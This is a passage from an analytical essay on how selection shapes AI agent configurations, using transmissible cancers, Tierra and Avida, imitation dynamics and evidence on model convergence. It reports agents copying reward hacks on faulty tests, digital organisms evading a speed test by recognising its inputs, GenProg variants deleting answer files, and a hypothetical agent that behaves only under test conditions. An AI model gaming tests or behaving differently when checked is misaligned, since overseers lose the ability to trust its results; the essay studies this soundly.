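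But a reset also deletes anything useful the agents have learned. Adler would be tempted to copy the most successful agents' notes into the master file first, and if the note about four subagents is among them, every agent in next month's fleet will start with that rule. This would be like using the fastest-growing cells of the oesophagus to make the next generation. An owner can avoid this by testing each note's effect on profit before keeping it, but that takes time, and rivals may skip the tests.

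Someone must also order the resets, or a program must run them on schedule. If Adler never set up such a program, an obedient fleet will not add one after Adler's death.

Owners have another advantage over bodies because they can choose what makes an agent multiply. A mutant cell in the oesophagus spreads by outgrowing its neighbours, whether or not it helps the organ function. Adler's scheduler at least counted something Adler wanted, and Adler would need only an afternoon to make it count profit instead. The comparison with cancer therefore best fits fleets whose owners measure the wrong thing or have stopped monitoring their agents.

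### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A clone of cells normally dies with the body, however successful it is. Configurations don't have this limit, because they are files. A few contagious cancers also avoid it, because their living cells pass from one animal to another. *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease* counts eleven species in which biologists have found such cancers. Two are vertebrates, the dog and the Tasmanian devil, and the rest are invertebrates.

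Tasmanian devils have two such cancers, which they spread by biting each other's faces. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* (Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues, 2023) uses the genomes of 119 tumours to estimate that one cancer began around 1986 and the other around 2011. All cells of the older cancer descend from a single female, who must have died decades ago. Both cancers are usually fatal, and the disease has reduced devil populations by up to 80 per cent.

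The dog cancer is much older and milder. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* estimates that it arose about 4,000 to 8,500 years ago in a dog related to Alaskan Malamutes. The cancer spreads through mating, usually disappears after three to nine months and rarely kills, so it has little effect on the number of dogs. It now occurs in at least 90 countries, according to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*.

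Such cancers are rare because they have to overcome two obstacles. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* identifies these as getting from one body to another and surviving the new host's immune system. The older devil cancer survives the immune system by turning down the genes for the surface molecules that would identify its cells as foreign. A configuration spreads more easily, because anyone with access can copy it and the new owner usually wants it for its good record. The note about four subagents could reach Brandt's fleet inside an otherwise excellent set of prompts. To reject it, Brandt would have to read the prompts or measure what the new agents cost.

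The dog cancer also suggests that what lasts need not be well adapted. In *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (2019), Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little sign that selection is still improving it and concluded that its long-term evolution is mostly genetic drift. Baez-Ortega told the University of Cambridge, in *The curious tale of the cancer ‘parasite’ that sailed the seas*, that the cancer is steadily deteriorating, though it will probably take tens of thousands of years to disappear. Similarly, a set of prompts might pass from owner to owner for years because it was good enough and nobody had a reason to remove it.

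These lineages also do not always stay separate from their hosts. The dog cancer has repeatedly taken mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, from the dogs it infected. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* shows that it has also incorporated a large piece of DNA from another cell. A configuration that picks up notes from every fleet it passes through would likewise soon have several ancestors.

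### Cheating that spreads by example

A habit can also spread through a fleet without any agent being copied, if agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that recognised particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

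Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file showing their teammates' earlier code and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

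Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in every network. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

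These agents disobeyed their instructions. The change came from agents copying behaviour, not from selection among them, since cheats left no more copies of themselves than honest agents did. The results still matter for obedient fleets, because a permitted habit could spread through the same kind of shared file. An agent that sees a teammate succeed with four subagents has even less reason to hold back than Vaid's agents had, because nobody has told it not to use them.

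Other results suggest that the spread of cheating has limits. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty file. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 per cent cheated, so ending agents after each job removed most of the effect. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The results also depended heavily on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

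### Agents that police one another

Owners who can't watch every agent might tell their agents to avoid those that follow the wrong rules. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested whether such instructions survive mutation and selection. In a simulated economy, 50 agents grew barley and 50 grew hops. They had to trade to make beer, then chose how much to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In each round 40 farms closed, and their replacements went to existing agents in proportion to what they had invested. A new farm inherited its parent's written principles. After every round the agents revised their principles in light of recent results, and an agent had a one-in-four chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch.

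Chassang compared four sets of starting principles. *Altruists* gave humans at least half their beer and traded with anyone. *Enforcers* also refused to trade with agents that did not commit to giving at least 40 per cent. *Norm enforcers* followed the same rules and also refused to trade with agents that weren't selective about their own partners. *Pragmatic* norm enforcers gave less when a partner was selfish, and relaxed their trading rules when the average gift fell below 40 per cent. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 rounds.

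| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Units given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Policing slowed the decline but never stopped it. In the last twenty rounds, populations that began with any of the first three sets gave humans only about 6 per cent. The principles usually turned selfish gradually, as agents weakened them, attached conditions or replaced them with advice about growth and seeds. An agent could still be following its principles faithfully after they had ceased to be the ones people had written.

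Chassang's mathematical model helps explain the collapse. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, which leaves selfish agents to trade among themselves. If a fraction *u* of the population is selfish, a selfish agent finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* but, if it gives half its beer away, invests only the other half. Selfish agents therefore grow faster when *u* is greater than (1 − *u*)/2, or when they make up more than a third of the population. Because mutations keep occurring, chance eventually carries the population past that point, and is much less likely to carry it back. With ten agents and very rare mutations, the population would consist of enforcers only about 0.2 per cent of the time in the long run. Pragmatic enforcers do better because they stop making sacrifices when they are in the minority.

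The model includes no human control, but a living owner could undo the drift by restoring the original principles every few rounds. Agents in the model can also read each other's principles, which may be unrealistic between rival companies but would be easy inside Adler's fleet.

Chassang notes that cooperation in human groups often helps the whole group grow, whereas giving beer to humans only slows the agents' expansion. Fleets differ from bodies in the same way. Cells that hold back from dividing help build a body that can reproduce, and its reproduction is their only route to the next generation, so selection among bodies has favoured ways of restraining cell division. Selection among fleets could similarly favour defences against the rule about four subagents, because that rule halves profits. It would not favour defences that protect the payments to Brandt's family, because the fleet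 would grow faster if its agents gradually stopped making them. Brandt or the family would have to install and maintain those defences.

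## What self-copying programs did in Tierra and Avida

Adler's fleet and its rule about four subagents are invented, but researchers have run populations of self-copying programs since the early 1990s. These programs had no owners and no instructions to obey, so the experiments can't settle whether agents displace owners. They do show how selection changes software over thousands of generations, sometimes in ways the experimenter didn't want.

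### Ray's 80-instruction ancestor

The ecologist Thomas Ray described one of the first such systems, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the programs take turns running for a short time. A program can write only in its own block of memory and in a block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code.

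Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. To copy itself, the ancestor searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length. It then reserves a block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy, which gets its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later one takes 813.

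When about 375 programs have filled 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper begins to remove them. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removes the one at the top. Programs move up when they make errors, so the reaper tends to remove badly flawed ones early. The risk of removal also rises with age.

Tierra has three sources of variation. It flips a random bit somewhere in memory about once every 10,000 steps, and it miscopies a bit about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also occasionally carries out an instruction slightly wrong, for example by adding two instead of one.

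Ray gave the programs no goal and did not choose which of them to copy, so Tierra is an ecosystem scenario and has no breeder. But he did set the rule for how much time each program got, and this strongly affected which programs won. If all programs get turns of the same length, short programs finish copying themselves sooner and tend to win. Ray could instead give long programs more than their share of time, and in one such run programs grew to over 23,000 instructions. Adler's scheduler had the same kind of influence through its formula for assigning places.

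When the rule favoured short programs, programs shrank quickly. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the shortest had 22 instructions and copied themselves in 146 steps, which made them 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. A program from a much longer run copied three instructions in each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. At the highest mutation rates, where mutations hit at least half the programs in each generation, populations often died out, as expected from the error threshold.

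### Parasites that run their neighbours' code

Some programs became shorter by losing the code that copies them. In the ancestor, one pattern marks the start of the copying code and a slightly different one marks the end of the program. A single flipped bit can turn the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring contains only the first 45 and has no copying code.

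Such a program would leave no descendants on its own. But if it doesn't find the copying code in its own block, it searches nearby memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions in each direction. If an intact program is within that distance, the short program's processor runs the neighbour's copying code. That code copies whatever block the processor has on record, which is the short program's own. Ray called these programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run. They did not damage their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space and took less time to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach, made errors and moved up the reaper's queue, and the hosts then recovered.

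Some hosts with 79 instructions then resisted the parasites and dominated for long periods, until a parasite with 51 instructions overcame their resistance. Other programs, called *hyper-parasites*, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Later, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could copy themselves only beside others like them. They were followed by cheats of 27 instructions, which sat between two such neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

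Tierra supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning about parasitism, but its parasites could evolve only because Ray let programs run each other's code. Parasites may also be able to evolve in an owner's fleet if its agents share files. Suppose one version of Adler's agent skips its own price checks whenever it finds another agent's results in a shared folder. It finishes more jobs, so Adler's scheduler gives it more places. As agents that check prices become rare, the folder empties and the work gets worse. If Adler never said who should check prices, every agent has still obeyed its instructions.

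Parasites also kept Tierra's populations varied. Ray let twenty sizes of host compete for 30 million steps, and only the eight smallest survived. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, sixteen sizes survived, including the parasite. That is a single comparison, but it suggests that the most efficient copier does not always replace the rest.

### Rewards for logic in Avida

Ray called Tierra's programs "wild" because they did no useful work. He proposed putting useful code into them and giving them processor time according to how well it ran. Avida, a later system, allocates processor time in much this way. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how selection builds a complicated ability out of simpler ones.

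Each population had room for 3,600 programs on a grid. Its ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Each new program took a place next to its parent, or the parent's own, killing any program already there. Programs received numbers as input and got more processor time for correctly computing any of nine logic functions. The two easiest functions each doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Because the rewards multiplied, a program that performed all eight simpler functions ran about a million times as fast as one of equal length that performed none.

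EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU in another 50, and it evolved in none of them, although these populations produced more variants on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). No particular one of the eight simpler functions was essential. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations in which one or two of them earned no reward.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. It depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. The change just before it had destroyed one of the easiest functions and cut the program's rate of copying by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change, EQU disappeared. Only two programs had ever carried the damaged version, yet the eventual winners descended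 from them.

Here selection produced adaptations in the demanding sense, through accumulated redesign. The shift towards terse prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' market may not have been an adaptation in that sense. The experiment also shows how much power remains with whoever sets the rewards. All the populations had the same ancestor and mutation rates, so the difference between 23 successes and none came entirely from the researchers' list of rewards. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 would have been harmful if EQU had earned nothing. If two owners ran populations like these with different lists and then exchanged lists, the results would depend on the list and not on the owner. Avida is therefore evidence against strong displacement wherever owners still control what their agents are rewarded for.

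### When slower copiers win

The program that copies itself fastest does not always spread, because its success also depends on how well its mutated copies reproduce. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower type always won once the rate was high enough.

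Suppose one type copies itself 1.5 times as fast as another, but nine in ten of its altered copies fail, while only three in ten of the slower type's do. If a fraction *m* of all copies is altered, the faster type grows in proportion to 1.5(1 − 0.9*m*) and the slower one in proportion to 1 − 0.3*m*. The slower type outgrows the faster one when *m* is above about 48 per cent. Wilke told Caltech that organisms can, in a way, trade copying speed for robustness.

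Wilke and Adami (2003) draw on a theory in which selection at high mutation rates acts on whole groups of related sequences instead of on individuals. A family of similar configurations is therefore another candidate for the unit of selection. For AI agents, this matters mainly when owners replace the underlying model. A trading prompt that Adler has tuned to one model's quirks may earn more this year but fail on the next model, while a plainer prompt works tolerably on both. Over several upgrades, the plainer prompt could spread further unless Adler repairs the tuned one each time.

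### Programs that stopped copying during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, who worked on both of these Avida studies, once tried to prevent a population from evolving faster copying so that he could study robustness to mutation separately from speed. Every time a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

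Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They therefore appeared not to reproduce in the test, but copied themselves faster than their ancestors had in the population, where the inputs were different.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same range as the ordinary ones. This helped, but speeds still rose because whether some organisms performed the tasks that made them faster now depended on chance. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test and being let through. On the third attempt, Ofria succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

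These programs were only a few dozen or a few hundred instructions long, but the test could produce evasion without any intent on their part. Suppose that 10,000 mutants are faster than their parents and that ten of these happen to stop when they receive the test inputs. The test deletes the other 9,990, so the share of fast mutants with this quirk rises from one in a thousand to all of them. A trait that looks right only in the test passes as easily as one that is right everywhere.

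Boudry argues that deception would be truly Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and if their deceptiveness were heritable and useful where the selection takes place. In this view, language models appear deceptive mostly because they continue the kinds of stories people write, and developers then train the behaviour out. Ofria's organisms fit this description of Darwinian deception well. They are evidence that it can happen, but they don't show whether it has happened to any AI model.

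An owner could easily make Ofria's first mistake. Suppose Adler tests every new version on last March's prices, which were calm, and rejects those that start more than one subagent per job. A version that starts extra subagents only when prices jump will pass, and if the scheduler rewards finished jobs, it will spread in the next turbulent month. Adler gave the agents no rule about subagents, so none of them has disobeyed or hidden anything. Measuring what each version does while it runs would catch such a version, much as Ofria's third method did.

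Filters can also fail when they test the work itself. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and copies variants according to how many tests they pass. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, one variant deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to that variant and all its peers. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so an owner can't use the collection to estimate how often tests fail like this.

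### Where copiers come from

Both Tierra and Avida start with a program that a person wrote to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code instead. Each run began with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters, and most of the strings did nothing when executed. In each round, the system joined strings in pairs, executed each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. The system had no goal and did not score the programs. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over in 40 per cent of runs.

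The takeovers happened about as often without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that copiers arose mainly from programs rewriting themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, qualifies this conclusion. It uses a new test that recognises a copier as soon as it appears, whether or not it later takes over. The original system produced its first copier after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million for strings of purely random characters. But random strings needed only about 450,000 when Knierim and colleagues made half the characters working instructions. A copier can therefore appear without any interaction between programs, though it needs interaction to spread.

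Whether copiers arise from random code also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand was 60 characters long. Copiers often took over when the researchers planted one, but none arose from random code in billions of executions.

AI agents don't have to go through this stage, because any computer will copy their files on command. The risk that a new copier faces early on is more relevant to them. When the researchers planted one working copier among random strings in the first system, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. In the rest, something probably destroyed it before it had multiplied. A good trading configuration may likewise be better at spreading than its rivals but still disappear by accident while only one running agent has it, for example if a server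 fails before anyone saves the agent's notes.

### Warriors written by a language model

In all these systems, new variants came from random changes or from code that programs happened to overwrite. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model instead. Its programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share memory and try to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and the system kept those that survived longest and outlasted their opponents.

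When the model wrote a warrior without any selection, it beat 1.7 per cent of human-designed warriors on average, and eight attempts together beat 22 per cent. Kumar and colleagues then used selection to evolve a separate specialist against each of 294 human warriors, and together these specialists beat 89 per cent. Part of the gain reflects more attempts, since each specialist came from a run of 1,000 modifications. The specialists were also brittle, as each beat or tied with only 28 per cent of the human warriors on average.

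In each round of the main experiment, a new warrior had to do well against all the previous champions. Over the rounds, the champions improved against human-written warriors they had never faced. Kumar and colleagues ran the experiment 96 times from different starting warriors. The champions of separate runs gradually became more alike in how they fared against each opponent, but not in their code. This convergence was weak and visible only when the researchers combined many runs.

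This comes closer to strong displacement than anything in Tierra or Avida, because a lineage's starting point mattered less as competition continued. If Adler and Brandt started with different agents and competed in one market, their agents might also come to behave similarly, even if their prompts still looked quite different. However, all 96 runs rewarded the same thing, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to two owners who want different things from their agents, which is the main way owners differ.

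### What carries over to agents with owners

These systems all support the claim that differences between configurations affect how many copies each one leaves. They also show that it can be hard to predict which differences will help. For example, nobody designed Tierra's parasites or programmed Ofria's organisms to stop copying themselves during a test.

These experiments only indirectly support the claim that obedient configurations differ because instructions leave much open. The programs had no owner's instructions to follow, but Avida's list of rewards similarly fixed a result and left the method open. The 23 populations that evolved EQU did so in many ways. The first programs to perform it used between 17 and 43 code instructions for it, and 20 of the 23 lost at least one simpler function that their parents had performed. An owner who rewards only the result should expect comparable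 variety in how agents achieve it and what they give up.

The speed of these systems is little evidence of whether AI agents' configurations replace one another faster than owners come and go. Ray's laptop carried out 12 million steps an hour, enough for a full memory of ancestors to copy itself about 40 times. But a Tierran program only has to copy itself to succeed, whereas a trading agent must first earn the money for its copies.

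Whether owners can cancel the effects of selection is the hardest question to answer from these experiments. In Tierra nobody was trying to. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that set their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours. Adler's fleet differs from Tierra because its agents must do something people will pay for to bring in money for copies. After Adler's death the fleet is more like Avida, with rewards that depend on the market. No single person chose those rewards, but living people can still change them, for example by taxing a kind of trade or refusing to do business with the fleet.

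Ofria's case is the only one in which somebody tried to hold a trait fixed against selection. Ofria could pause the world at every mutation and test each mutant before it entered the population, and still needed three attempts. A company has less control than that over its agents. Ofria also had the advantage of knowing exactly which quantity was supposed to stay constant and watching it, whereas Adler's trustees would have to notice that something was rising before they could look for the reason.

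## Rival owners who copy winning AI configurations

Unlike programs in Tierra and Avida, which could spread only by taking space from other programs, an AI configuration can spread among owners without any of them failing. If Brandt sees that Adler's agents earn more and switches to copies of them, Adler's configuration gains thousands of agents and both owners stay in business. This copying could make owners alike only in their methods, or in their goals as well.

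### From imitation to the replicator equation

Suppose a fraction *x* of owners use configuration X and the rest use Y. From time to time, each owner looks at the results of another owner picked at random. The first owner switches to the other's configuration only if the other did better, with a probability proportional to the gap in results.

Assume for now that X always does better. The owner who is looking uses Y with probability 1 − *x*, and the owner they look at uses X with probability *x*. So a fraction *x*(1 − *x*) of all comparisons could win X a new user, and none could lose it one. If *r* is the number of comparisons each owner makes in a year multiplied by the probability of switching, the share of X grows at the rate

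d*x*/d*t* = *r* *x*(1 − *x*).

This is the *replicator equation* for two types, which biologists also use for organisms that reproduce at different rates. X spreads slowly at first because few owners come across it, fastest when half of them use it, and slowly again at the end because few are left to switch. *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) also derives the equation as the inflow of imitators minus the outflow, and lets the gap in results depend on how many others use each strategy.

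*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) shows that, with more than two configurations, each one's share grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its results exceed the average. A mediocre configuration can therefore gain users for a while, as long as most of the others are worse.

### Ninety-nine years or five

Suppose an owner's capital grows by 10 per cent a year with AI configuration X and by 5 per cent with Y. Owners using X start with 1 per cent of all capital, and owners using Y hold the rest. If no owner copies another's configuration, the ratio of X users' capital to Y users' capital starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year. X users hold half of all capital after ln(99)/ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 years.

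Now suppose that owners do copy, and that a hundred of them start with equal capital, one using X and the rest using Y. Each looks at one other owner a month, and one in twelve of the Y users who see X's results switches to X, so *r* is 1 a year. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of X users to Y users grows by a factor of e^(*rt*), so half the owners use X after ln(99)/1, or 4.6 years.

The first owner of X gains very little as X spreads. After 4.6 years, that owner's share of all capital has risen from 1 per cent to at most 1.2 per cent, while the share of owners using X has risen from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The spread of a configuration is therefore not evidence that any owner is gaining on the others.

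The rate of 1 a year is invented. Important industrial innovations have typically taken five to ten years to reach half the firms in an industry, and often longer, so this rate is fast but not absurd. Even much slower imitation would outpace growth in the example, as long as *r* is above about 0.047. At that rate, roughly one in twenty owners who see a better result in a given year acts on it.

### Copying under uncertainty

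Real owners rarely know a rival's long-run average. They see one good year, which may have been luck. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that the replicator equation still holds in a large population if owners compare single results. Some X users will then copy a Y user who was just lucky, but the net rate of switching between X and Y is exactly what the average results would predict.

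The proof holds only if the chance of switching is proportional to the gap in returns. Suppose one configuration earns 2 per cent every year, while another earns 10 per cent one year in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1 per cent. The steady configuration leads by 2 points in nine years out of ten, and the erratic one leads by 8 points in the tenth. With proportional switching, the relative rates of switching are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 towards the steady configuration and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 towards the erratic one, so the steady one spreads. If the chance of switching rises with the square of the gap, because people notice spectacular results and ignore modest ones, the rates become 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. The erratic configuration then spreads, even though it earns its users less on average.

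Competition can favour a practice that nobody understands. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian proposed explaining markets without assuming that firms maximise profit or foresee the results of their actions. In his account, actions that happen to succeed survive, imitation spreads them, and innovation supplies new ones. Alchian wrote, in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits" determine which firms survive, whatever their reasoning or motives. The usual illustration is a crowd of drivers who leave Chicago by different roads, only one of which has petrol stations. The drivers on that road get furthest, however they chose it.

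An owner can benefit from copying a rival's winning AI configuration without knowing why it works. But an owner who can't tell which part of the configuration earned the money might also copy parts that didn't help, since copying all of it takes no more effort than copying one line.

### If owners copy only methods

In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children supply the values, and the guard supplies the labour. AI agents could likewise do all the work while human values still determine its purpose.

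If methods can be separated from goals this cleanly, copying is good for owners. Suppose Adler is alive and has 60 per cent of the capital, and Brandt has 40 per cent. As long as both use X and reinvest what it earns, their fortunes grow at the same rate and the split stays 60 to 40. Whenever they spend, 60 per cent goes to what Adler wants and 40 per cent to what Brandt wants. Swapping their agents would make no difference, because the agents are the same. The outcome depends only on who the owners are and how much they started with, which is the opposite of strong displacement.

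Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which discusses AI that does not share human values. The assumption is that whatever such an AI might do to gain influence, people with similar resources and their own AI could do something equivalent, and decide later how to use the influence. Under this assumption, a philanthropist and an AI that wants only paperclips would run the same businesses and sign the same treaties, and would behave differently only when they finally used their influence. The assumption holds more easily for rival human owners, since their goals usually differ less.

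Carlsmith lists several ways in which the assumption can fail, and most of them apply to owners:

- some owners refuse to lie, cheat or cause suffering, and so can't copy a strategy that requires it;
- some have people to protect, which costs money and gives rivals something to threaten;
- some pay to keep their values from drifting, while others don't mind if they drift;
- some goals are easier than others to persuade people of;
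- owners who don't stop to think may move faster, even if they would regret the result.

Small handicaps compound. If Brandt's scruples reduce the growth of Brandt's capital to 9 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 10, then after fifty years the ratio of Brandt's capital to theirs will be only 63 per cent of what it was at the start.

Carlsmith's main worry is locust-like values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. If two owners are each afraid to spend because the other might not, both gain by agreeing to spend more. A rival with locust-like values gains nothing from such an agreement, because there is nothing it would rather do with the resources. Adler's fleet comes close to this after Adler's death, because it reinvests everything and nobody is left who could agree on its behalf to slow down. Brandt can match such a fleet only by giving up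 the payments that were the reason for having one. Carlsmith describes the standard answer to such rivals as preventing or limiting the competition itself, which is much harder than striking a bargain.

### If the copy brings a spending rule with it

An owner can't tell from the figures of 10 and 5 per cent why X grows faster. Its agents may be better traders, or agents of both kinds may earn the same and differ only in how much they pay out, as Clarke's and Diaz's did. In the second case, an owner who installs X after seeing only the growth figures is copying another owner's decision to pay out less.

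This owner would soon notice, because the payments would stop. Other defaults are harder to notice, such as how much risk counts as normal, which customers the agents drop first, or what they leave out of reports. Suppose every owner adopts a new configuration once a year and checks it against what they want. Each year, 10 per cent of the owners who still have their own rule on one such matter overlook the new default and never correct it. After ten years, 35 per cent of owners (0.9^10) still have their own rule, and after twenty years 12 per cent do. The other owners' agents follow a copied default, even though the owners may want the same things as before.

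Such defaults can spread even if they don't help a configuration spread, as long as they are in the same files as something that does. Owners could therefore converge on a default that is useless to all of them.

### How much are AI users converging?

Many companies now build on the same few models. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms, from start-ups to some of the largest companies, are adopting Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The investigators looked closely at the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in The Record article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that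 these companies used the models to help customers, write code and take inventory.

A firm can end up using a shared model it never chose. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office says that Cursor's coding agent is based on Kimi, a Chinese model, and that large defence contractors write software with Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that developers can adapt and rename a model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. It also warns that a firm that adopts a model takes in its makers' priorities and assumptions.

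The committees wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models, but their examples are better evidence of convergence in tools than of convergence in goals. Airbnb and DoorDash share a type of supplier, but Airbnb still rents out rooms and DoorDash still delivers meals. Showing convergence in goals would require finding firms that changed what they were trying to achieve after they changed models.

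*Distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's answers, is closer to direct copying between rivals. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and conclude that distillation greatly shortened these companies' development times and reduced their costs.

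In this case, the copiers seem to have taken the methods without the values. Anthropic expects that models made this way will mostly lack its own models' safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in saying so because its models were the ones copied, but the reasoning is plausible, since a rival chooses which answers to collect and has no reason to collect refusals. Copiers can also pick up traits they don't know are there, as when the Sydney persona passed into another company's model without anyone asking for it.

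If copying were making AI systems alike, their answers should resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Answers from different models to the same request were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for answers picked at random from the whole collection. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to advertise phone cases. Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause, but suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote.

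Random pairs of answers are a weak comparison because answers to different requests, such as a motto and a recipe, will differ whoever writes them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that they were typically 70 to 72 per cent similar. Much of the original result therefore comes from answering the same question. Not all of it does, since pairs in the original study exceeded 80 per cent similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unknown whether people's answers would have been more varied.

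Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Two owners who use the same model can therefore still get different work from it if they ask for different things. A shared default would spread if neither thinks to ask, because they would then get much the same work.

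### Secrets, private data and crowded trades

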